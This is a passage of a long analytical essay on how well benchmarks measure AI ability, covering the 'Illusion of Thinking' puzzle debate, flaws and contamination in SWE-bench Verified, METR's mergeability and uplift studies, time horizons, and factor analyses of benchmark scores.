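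Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling caused the failures, since a model normally picks each token partly by chance. When they had DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token, its accuracy collapsed slightly earlier. This rules out sampling as the main cause, but a model can still make mistakes without it.

Lawsen then asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. His comment is awkward for the critics to cite, because the AI model Claude Opus wrote most of it and Lawsen had to correct its token arithmetic. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, calls it an "error-ridden joke" and says its creator has admitted this. The programming result is also weak evidence of reasoning, because a model could have memorised one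 of the many Hanoi programs in textbooks. A better test would change a rule so that the standard program no longer works, for example by banning moves straight from the first peg to the third.

### River crossings with no solution

Shojaee and colleagues also made the more basic error of marking models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. A two-seat boat can get up to three pairs across the river, a three-seat boat up to five, and a boat with four or more seats any number. But they used a three-seat boat for six or more pairs.

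They have withdrawn those cases, arguing that a larger boat "fundamentally changes the problem structure". They maintain that their conclusion still holds, because the models mostly failed with only three pairs, often by the fourth of 11 crossings.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable puzzles only. The model had little trouble with two-seat boats, including with three pairs, or with 100 pairs in a four-seat boat. It did worst with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat. The 100-pair puzzle has a simple solution, in which two pairs repeatedly cross and one pair brings the boat back, so nobody ever leaves their agent. But this still takes 197 correct crossings, so length alone did not make the model fail. The number of pairs was also a poor measure of difficulty, although Shojaee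 and colleagues had used it as one.

The rerun gave the critics less support on Hanoi. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, so that it never had to write a long answer. It still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies working together struggled with as few as four, often moving discs back and forth legally but making no progress.

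Another observation favours the sceptics. Claude could solve five-disc Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but not the 11-move river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few river crossings in training, although the three-pair version is common online under names such as "jealous husbands". Still, the critic who reran the Hanoi test found that models seemed to do much better when Hanoi had its familiar name. If so, they were partly relying on a remembered solution, as Marcus's argument would predict.

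### From a failed task to a missing ability

Inferring a general limit on reasoning from a model's failure at a simple task assumes that anything with the general ability to reason would succeed at that task. This assumption is doubtful here. Few people could write out 1,023 Tower of Hanoi moves without a mistake, but their mistakes wouldn't show that they cannot reason.

The best-known argument of this kind concerns the perceptron, an early neural network. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book of proofs about what such networks can't compute. A single-layer perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, outputs 1 when

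w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t,

where w₁ and w₂ are weights and t is a threshold. The exclusive-or function, XOR, should output 1 when exactly one input is 1. This requires four things:

- For inputs 0 and 0, the output must be 0, so t ≥ 0.
- For 1 and 0, the output must be 1, so w₁ > t.
- For 0 and 1, the output must be 1, so w₂ > t.
- For 1 and 1, the output must be 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

The second and third conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights can satisfy all the conditions, so training the network longer won't help.

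Adding one more layer lets the network compute XOR. Let unit a output 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, and unit b output 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5. A final unit that outputs 1 when a − b > 0.5 then gives XOR. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers would help, but they suspected that extending their work to deeper networks would be sterile. Researchers at the time had no good way to train such networks, and people often blame the book for a long decline in funding and interest. The theorem is still true of the network it describes, but it was a mistake to apply it to neural networks in general.

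*The Illusion of Thinking* has a weaker foundation than that, because it reports what particular models did with particular prompts and proves nothing about what models of this kind can learn. A single success could therefore refute its conclusion. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) looked for such successes to test the claim that language models only recombine surface patterns of words. They described invented languages to five models without giving examples, choosing rules that conflict with ordinary word patterns. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim, but Zimmerman and colleagues do not present it as evidence of general reasoning.

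### Performance and competence

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the knowledge or ability someone has, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A child may understand a word before being able to pronounce it. Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability they want to measure, such as having to remember a long instruction.

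Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether such demands affect weaker models more. They measured each ability in two ways, using 13 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. In the more demanding version, the model had to write the answer. In the less demanding version, Hu and Frank only checked whether the model gave $1.50 a higher probability than $3. They compared the same two methods on number patterns. For word prediction and grammar, they compared asking the model a question with reading the probabilities it gave to words or sentences.

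Models generally did better with the less demanding method, and the gap tended to shrink as models got larger. This trend was statistically significant for number patterns, word prediction and grammar, but not for trick questions like the one about the coat. In one model family, Pythia, the gap changed little with size. Hu and Frank also tested one model on number patterns and word prediction at ten points in its training, and its abilities appeared earlier in training with the less demanding method.

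So a weak model's low score is less evidence that it lacks an ability than it seems. But an easier test can also make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. On the trick questions, the small models gave the right answer slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but they gave some other answer a much higher probability than either, so their slight preference hardly shows a hidden ability to solve the problem.

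Whether long answers are a task demand depends on what the puzzles are meant to measure. Writing out 255 moves is an extra burden if the puzzles test planning, but it is the ability being tested if they test reliable execution of a procedure. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to measure both, which is partly why the two sides were arguing about different things. Defenders of the models also need evidence that the models have the competence, since otherwise they could excuse any failure as a problem of performance.

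*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) provides some of this evidence. It gave OpenAI's o4-mini an efficient strategy for each puzzle and checked separately whether the model chose the right move and whether it updated the board correctly. In Checker Jumping, most errors came from updating the board. On the hardest steps, the model typically left out one checker from a long row of identical ones, a copying error that is hard to describe as a failure to plan. In Hanoi, where every disc has its own number, most errors were wrong choices of move. The Checker Jumping failures are therefore easier than the Hanoi failures to attribute to performance rather than competence.

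### What a limit claim needs

The critic who reran the Hanoi test proposed three conditions for a good claim that language models have a limit. The claim should rest on a strong empirical trend or on theory that applies to real models, not on a few toy examples. Its proponents should address the reasons people expect a lot from these models, such as their ability to write software, and explain why the limit will matter anyway. They should also explain why the limit will survive further progress, given how many earlier weaknesses researchers have removed.

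These conditions are demanding, but a claim about a general limit should meet them. The XOR result meets the first for single-layer networks but fails the third for neural networks in general. *The Illusion of Thinking* fails all three. Its results come from four puzzles, one of which included unsolvable instances. It does not reconcile these results with the models' success at programming, or give a reason to expect the next generation to fail in the same way. Its data support only the narrower claim that these models became unreliable when the puzzles exceeded certain sizes.

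The same critic asked why anyone should judge a language model without the tools people use with it. A chatbot that can run code will solve 15-disc Hanoi in moments. Shojaee and colleagues, like Marcus, compare the test to a teacher asking a student to solve an integral by hand. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands the method. Shojaee and colleagues add that a model that cannot follow steps reliably may not use tools reliably either. Marcus sees success with code as support for his own view, since he has long advocated combining neural networks with symbolic programs.

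Both positions are reasonable, because whether a test should allow tools depends on whether the claim is about the trained model or the system that people use. Marcus's conclusion that language models are a poor replacement for conventional algorithms is true of the model alone, but it matters little to someone whose chatbot can write and run the algorithm. It matters more when no program can do the work, such as applying a long rulebook to hundreds of letters, but puzzle scores don't measure how often a model would fail at that.

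### Newer models and the claim that survives

Later models still fail on large puzzles when they have to work unaided. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles such as Hanoi, sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy again fell sharply beyond a certain difficulty, often by more than 50 per cent.

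Some researchers interpret a sudden collapse in accuracy as a sign of brittle heuristics, because they expect a genuine reasoner to get worse gradually. They also note that small errors compound, so accuracy falls steeply when each new disc roughly doubles the number of moves. A solver who understood the Tower of Hanoi perfectly but made an average of one slip per hundred moves would solve 73 per cent of five-disc puzzles and 8 per cent of eight-disc ones. A sudden fall is therefore poor evidence for either brittle heuristics or compounding errors.

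Pushkin and Abbé found a more irregular pattern. They gave each Checker Jumping move to a separate call of the model, which received only the current board and the strategy, and took a vote among repeated answers. GPT-5.2 solved 20 per cent of puzzles with 13 checkers a side but 100 per cent of those with 14, so there was no single size above which it failed. Its errors were concentrated on a few boards that it got wrong nearly every time, which voting cannot correct.

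To fix this, Pushkin and Abbé had the model write out the next eight steps whenever its answers disagreed, starting from both the current and the previous board. They discarded any run that contradicted the moves already made and took a vote among the rest. GPT-5.2 solved 80 per cent of puzzles with 17 checkers a side, which take 323 moves. It used no tools, but each solution took about 44 million tokens. They also cite work by Meyerson and colleagues, who used separate calls and voting to complete a million-step Hanoi task without an error.

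Models have done much better in research mathematics. Benjamin Todd records that they had reached 94 per cent on FrontierMath by September 2026. These models were newer than those in the puzzle studies, so they may also be better at Hanoi. But they were still language models that reason at length before answering, the approach that Shojaee and colleagues thought might be meeting fundamental barriers. Failure with eight discs in 2025 was therefore a poor guide to how far that approach could go in mathematics.

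The evidence does support the narrower claim that language models up to early 2026 often made mistakes when they had to carry out hundreds of simple, dependent steps without tools, even when they had the method. This is consistent with the trouble small attention-based networks have with state tracking, although nobody has shown that the cause is the same. Splitting up the work and checking it can greatly reduce the errors, so this weakness is not a limit on what a system built from such models can do. Some of the difficulty may also come from notation. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers, so that no two look alike, would prevent many of the copying errors, but they have not yet tested this.

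## SWE-bench Verified and claims about software engineering ability

People who defended language models against the puzzle results often pointed to how well the models write software. For about 18 months, the usual evidence was SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects. Its problems resemble ordinary work far more than the Tower of Hanoi does, and models can use tools to solve them. But each problem still isolates one part of a programmer's job, repairing a fault that somebody else has found and described.

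### How one item works

Open-source projects keep their code in public repositories. Anyone can report a bug by opening an issue and propose a fix in a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge the change into the main code. One issue in Django, a Python toolkit for building websites, was that it accepted usernames ending in a line break. Django checked each username against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, in which `$` matches either at the end of the text or just before a final line break. The fix replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the end.

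OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the repair. The model usually works as an agent, so it can open files and run commands before it submits a change. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set failed on the old code and should now pass, in this case because Django rejects the faulty usernames. The second set passed before and should still pass, which catches repairs that break something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

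These tests cannot show whether the code is readable, adequately documented or consistent with the project's conventions. The model also does not have to decide what to build, because the maintainers have already decided. A model that scores 80 per cent can make most of these repairs work, but the score does not measure how much of a software engineer's job it can do.

### The audit of February 2026

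The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many vague problems and unfair tests. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of its problems, with three engineers on each, and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. The best models solved about half of them in early 2025 and 80.9 per cent by February 2026. OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

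Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed to 6 percentage points in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models' limitations or faults in the problems. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these problems.

The most common fault was tests that accepted only one particular solution. In one item, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. Other tests check for features that the task description doesn't mention. One pull request fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the benchmark's description covers only one. OpenAI later found similar problems in another coding benchmark. It explained that people write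 such tests to check one specific change, often after long discussions that the model does not see.

A model that failed the 82 faulty problems and solved the rest of the 500 would score 83.6 per cent, so the best models were already close to the highest score they could fairly get. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had estimated that only 5 to 10 per cent of the items were flawed, partly because maintainers had merged a fix for every issue. The merged fixes are good evidence that the issues were solvable, but they do not show that the tests accept every good solution. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

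The audit also found contamination: models had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors judged nearly impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies on every item. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some items. Gemini 3 Flash did this for the username problem when given only the problem's ID number.

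This establishes that contamination occurred, but OpenAI did not measure how much it raised scores. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as six months of progress at the top of the benchmark. But earlier models may also have seen the solutions, in which case contamination would explain less of the improvement. OpenAI's conclusion that gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark is plausible, but the audit does not prove it.

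### Passing tests and getting merged

Even with perfect tests and no contamination, a change that passes may still be unusable. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. The model passed the hidden tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes and judged that none was ready to merge.

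Eleven of those 15 had failed the tests, so the comparison depends on the four that passed. All four lacked adequate tests, and three had poor documentation. Zero out of four is compatible with a true rate of almost one half. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took. By that estimate, the agent's work still had value, though much less than the test result suggested.

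A larger study by METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified itself. Four maintainers from three of its projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 items. Almost all of these changes had passed the tests, and they came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. They were not told which changes were written by humans and which by AI.

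The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written changes, so some rejections reflect differences in taste or standards. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent. For example, a model whose changes the maintainers would merge 34 per cent of the time gets an adjusted score of 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 percentage points lower than their test scores on average, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style, but others failed to solve the problem or broke other code.

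This is good evidence that the test scores overstated how often the models produced usable changes. The models may still have been able to write acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a change after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current models.

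### The trial of experienced developers

METR had also measured usefulness more directly, in a randomised trial published in July 2025. In the trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, although they believed it had made them faster. The best models could by then solve about half of SWE-bench Verified. METR suggested that the extra work needed to make AI-written code mergeable partly explained why developers were slower despite these scores.

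The result is evidence about skilled developers working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025, but it is now a poor guide to how AI affects programmers. A follow-up that began later that year suggested the opposite effect. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4 per cent less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. Many developers also withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the estimates of time saved are too low. In its February progress report, METR (2026) discusses other ways to measure the effect, such as automated analysis of transcripts from coding agents.

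METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This pilot covers a single task with a measurable result, and it compares two models rather than AI with no AI. But it suggests that the newer model was more useful to people as well as better on benchmarks.

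### Training towards the benchmark

Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers start to train models on similar problems. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, August 2026) lists five possible explanations for a higher score on SWE-bench Verified. Each explanation predicts different results on other tests.

| Explanation of the gain | What one would expect to find |
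|---|---|
| General programming ability | Gains on very different coding tasks as well |
| Ability at this kind of repair only | Gains on new issues from other projects, but not on other coding tasks |
| Familiarity with the benchmark's format, workflow or software | A smaller gain when the format or tools change |
| Accidental training on the test problems | A smaller gain on problems written after training |
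| A mixture of these | Partial gains on several of the tests above |

Shibaev and colleagues tested whether gains on SWE-bench Verified carry over to other coding tasks. They used seven publicly released models with 7 billion or 32 billion weights, which other developers had trained further on records of agents resolving issues. That training had raised the models' SWE-bench Verified scores by 13 to 33 points. Three of the new tests used Django's code, because 46 per cent of the benchmark's items come from Django. In these tests, the models had to write a missing function, complete a half-written one, and find and repair a broken one. A fourth test, LiveCodeBench, consists of self-contained programming problems.

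If the extra training had improved general ability, scores should have risen on most of these tests. Compared with the same models before the extra training, 18 of 28 scores fell and 10 rose. One model's score for writing functions dropped from 52.9 to 5.9 per cent, partly because the model no longer followed the instructions.

Shibaev and colleagues also trained two models on each of the Django tasks separately. Scores on the trained task rose every time, by 5 to 23 points, but scores on the other tests fell in 13 of 18 comparisons.

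These results are strong evidence against treating a gain on SWE-bench Verified as a gain in general coding ability, at least for models of this size, but weaker evidence that nothing carried over. Six of the seven models got slightly better at writing functions. Each Django score comes from one run on 359 problems and has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so many of the small changes in either direction could be noise. The Django tests also required an answer in a single response, while the extra training had taught the models to work in many steps with tools, so a skill such as searching a repository would not have helped.

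Shibaev and colleagues recommend different evidence for different claims. Researchers who propose a training method should test it on a varied set of coding tasks and report which abilities carry over. A company that wants a model for one narrow purpose should have its own staff try it on real work. For the most capable models, they recommend open-ended trials, such as programming competitions between teams with different AI assistants. They still consider a single benchmark useful for quick checks during development and accept that large differences between models usually appear on most tests.

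### Grading for mergeability

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to build the maintainer's judgement into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, for which more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. They also specified what would stop them from merging a change. A change that fails any of these blocking criteria scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total that also covers criteria such as style and the quality of its tests.

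Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. It also leaves more for the model to work out. If the instructions mention a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the model should repair both. A model that repaired only the first would get credit on SWE-bench Verified, unless the hidden tests covered the second.

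| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 (%) | FrontierCode 2.0 (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | 24.6 |

Because accepted changes can get partial credit, the share of changes that clear the blocking criteria is at least as high as the score. But the maintainers do not inspect each change, so they might refuse some that meet their written criteria.

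Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third place to sixth on the company's new test, FrontierCode 2.0. Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further with reinforcement learning, which raised Kimi's scores by 4.5 to 5.8 points on four coding benchmarks, according to *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). On FrontierCode 2.0, which came out a month later, SWE-2 leads Kimi by 6.2 points. The gain therefore carried over to harder tasks, unlike most of the gains that Shibaev and colleagues tested. The two results do not conflict, because Kimi K3 is far larger than the models in their study and the new tasks are much closer to those that Cognition had already used.

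SWE-2's position relative to other companies' models did not carry over from FrontierCode 1.1 to 2.0. It trailed GPT-6 Astra by 3.3 points on 1.1 and by 18.9 points on 2.0. There was already a large gap on Terminal-Bench 4, where SWE-2 scored 27.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9. Anyone who relied on FrontierCode 1.1 alone would have correctly concluded that the extra training helped, but would have greatly overestimated how close SWE-2 was to the best models.

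### Time horizons and the pace of improvement

A benchmark that gives the wrong level may still show how fast models are improving. METR tracks this with a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, call the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, researchers fit a curve such as

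P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(b log₂ t − a)),

where t is the time a person needs, and a and b are constants fitted to the model's results. The horizon is the value of t at which the probability is one half, 2^(a/b). If t is in minutes, a is 6 and b is 1, the horizon is 64 minutes, and the model has a 27 per cent chance of completing a task twice as long.

In the study with maintainers, METR calculated two horizons for each model, one from the automated tests and one from the maintainers' decisions.

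| Model, in order of release | Horizon by tests (minutes) | Horizon by maintainers (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 |

The newest model did better than the oldest on both the tests and maintainer review, so the test scores correctly showed the direction of progress. They were less reliable for ranking individual models. GPT-5 ranked second on the tests but tied for last in maintainer review, largely because of poor code quality. The time horizon grew about twelvefold when measured by tests and fourfold when measured by maintainer review, but SWE-bench Verified contains too few long tasks to estimate either precisely. METR found that adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference shrank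 to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had been the best available at release. It is therefore uncertain whether progress was slower when judged by maintainers.

METR's main time horizons come from its own collection of tasks, most of them in software. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, while the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This supports trusting the trend more than the level, although the analysis could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would distort the trend too.

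Equal steps in human time are also not always equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the rapid early growth in the table's test-based horizons falls in the easier range, below 30 minutes.

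A collection of tasks also becomes less informative as models master it. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because few tasks were still hard enough to challenge the model. METR has since added longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results in November. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

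Models also kept improving on harder tasks and on tests that graded more than whether code worked, so contamination and training for one test explain only part of the rise in SWE-bench Verified scores. The rise was a good sign that successive models were getting better at programming, though it greatly overstated how much of their work people could use. It was much less informative about a model trained further on similar problems, because that model's gain might not extend beyond the benchmark.

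If the benchmark gets the trend right but overstates the level by a constant factor, models reach each level later than it indicates. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about six times longer when measured by tests than by maintainers' judgments. Newsroom America puts the doubling time in METR's original plot at four months. At that pace, a model would reach the same horizon by the maintainers' standard between ten and eleven months later. But nobody has established that the factor stays constant, and progress may be slower where success is hard to check. In one of the November tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

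## Whether many benchmarks together measure one general ability

A single benchmark can overstate a model's ability because its tests have faults or because developers trained towards it, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Combining many benchmarks should help, since they are unlikely to share all the same faults. But a combined score measures general ability only if the abilities the benchmarks test have a lot in common.

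Different benchmarks rank models in largely the same order. Epoch AI ranked models on about 15 benchmarks and compared the rankings pair by pair. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. A model that does well at mathematics will therefore usually do well at coding too.

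### The one-factor model

The simplest explanation is that one general ability affects every score. In the one-factor model,

score = loading × general ability + specific part + noise,

where the score is the number of points above or below the test's average. The loading belongs to the test and gives the number of points that one extra unit of general ability adds. The specific part is a model's particular strength or weakness on that test. The noise is luck, which would change if the model took the test again. The table gives invented scores for five models on three tests.

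| Model | General ability | Mathematics | Coding | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 21 | 18 | 62 |
| B | −1 | 32 | 34 | 64 |
| C | 0 | 51 | 39 | 69 |
| D | 1 | 68 | 48 | 72 |
| E | 2 | 78 | 61 | 83 |
| Average | 0 | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| Loading | | 15 | 10 | 5 |

Nobody can observe general ability directly, so a program finds the abilities and loadings that best reproduce the scores. The units of ability are arbitrary. Model B should score 40 + 10 × (−1) = 30 in coding. It scored 34, so the other 4 points are either a particular strength in coding or luck. If B beat its prediction again on fresh coding questions, strength in coding would be the more likely explanation.

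Now suppose that models A to D take a new law test and score 26, 32, 48 and 54. The straight line that best fits these scores is 45 + 10 × general ability, so the prediction for model E is 65. The prediction will be wrong if E is unusually good or bad at law, which we can't tell from its other scores. If no model had taken the law test, we couldn't estimate the test's loading, and could use the one-factor model to predict only that better models would tend to score higher.

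The method comes from research on human intelligence. In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who were good at classics also tended to be good at French, mathematics and telling musical notes apart. He proposed that a general factor, g, contributed to all of these. Under this model, if every test is rescaled so that its scores have a variance of 1, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on g, r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂. Researchers can check the model with any four tests, because r₁₂ × r₃₄ must equal r₁₃ × r₂₄, as both are the product of all four loadings. If every pair of tests correlated 0.73, each loading would be √0.73, or about 0.85, and general ability would account for 73 per cent of the variation in each test's scores.

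### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Few models have taken all the same benchmarks, because old ones become too easy and new ones replace them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore worked from incomplete data. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They used a curve instead of a straight line, because a score can't go below 0 or above 100 per cent:

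score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the difficulty. In their results, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and o3, a later OpenAI model, has 2.51. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 2, the predicted scores are 39 and 73 per cent. Epoch AI publishes updated estimates as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

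On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the capability estimates account for an average of 81 per cent of the variation. But those scores went into the estimates, so a good fit is unsurprising. METR's time horizon provides a better test. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from estimated capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60 per cent of the models that had both. On the remaining models, estimated capability accounted for 85 per cent of the variation. When they used individual benchmarks instead, the median for the 18 with enough data was 62 per cent, and SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average. Six benchmarks did better than the capability estimates, but each had results for at most 13 models.

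Some of this success comes from comparing models of very different ages. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so any two measures of progress will agree fairly well across several years, as Epoch AI itself warns. Suppose general ability contributes 0.73 to the variance of each test and everything else contributes 0.27, which gives a correlation of 0.73 between tests. Among models released within a few months of each other, the standard deviation of ability might be half as large. That would cut its variance to a quarter, about 0.18, and the correlation to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.27), or 0.40. An index can therefore reliably separate GPT-4 from GPT-5 and still be a poor guide for choosing between two new models.

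The scores also contain a smaller pattern that a single number doesn't capture. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. The second was barely larger than random data would produce. Models rank high on this second component if they are good at working as agents but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-ranked models were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

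### Model size and release date

Large models do better than small ones on most tests, so a general factor may partly measure size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns examined this with 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles on topics such as sarcasm, dates and shuffled objects. In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation the tasks shared. Models with more weights tended to score higher on this factor (R² = 0.47). When Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement between tasks, but most of the agreement remains.

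Kearns then proposed a structured capabilities model, in which size influences several abilities, and these abilities, plus errors specific to each task, determine the scores. He found three main factors, which accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variation, and concluded that the single general factor was an illusory proxy for size. However, his model also replaced straight lines with S-shaped curves. A version with the curves but without size produced almost the same three factors, at 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The dominant factor therefore broke up mainly because of the curves, and adding size made little difference.

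He also tested how well the abilities predicted a task he had left out of the analysis. He fitted each prediction to the lowest-scoring 80 per cent of models and checked it on the top 20 per cent. The table gives the average error over the 19 tasks.

| Basis of the prediction | Mean squared error on the top models |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 |
| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 |

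The structured model's advantage over principal components is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70 per cent of it comes from a single task, although the abstract presents the structured model as the more accurate predictor. The evidence that both methods predict better than model size is much more convincing, because both had a lower error on all 19 tasks. A model's results on other tasks are therefore far more useful than its size for predicting how it will do on a given task.

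In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work or the use of tools, measure something that general test scores miss. The data came from the July 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on every model. They covered 421 configurations on 12 benchmarks, four of them economic, with one model at two effort settings counted as two configurations. The main results use the 96 configurations with scores on all 12. Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead.

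Zhu first used a structural test to find how many factors the correlations justify. The test measures each factor's size in units of one benchmark's variation and keeps only factors larger than random data would produce. The largest factor had a size of 9.53 out of a possible 12, compared with 1.79 in random data. The second had a size of 0.91, compared with 1.57, so only the first passed. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor, even after Zhu removed the effect of release date.

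A predictive test suggested the opposite. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. An average of the other scores accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81 per cent, a small but statistically significant improvement. Release timing and scale alone accounted for 46 per cent.

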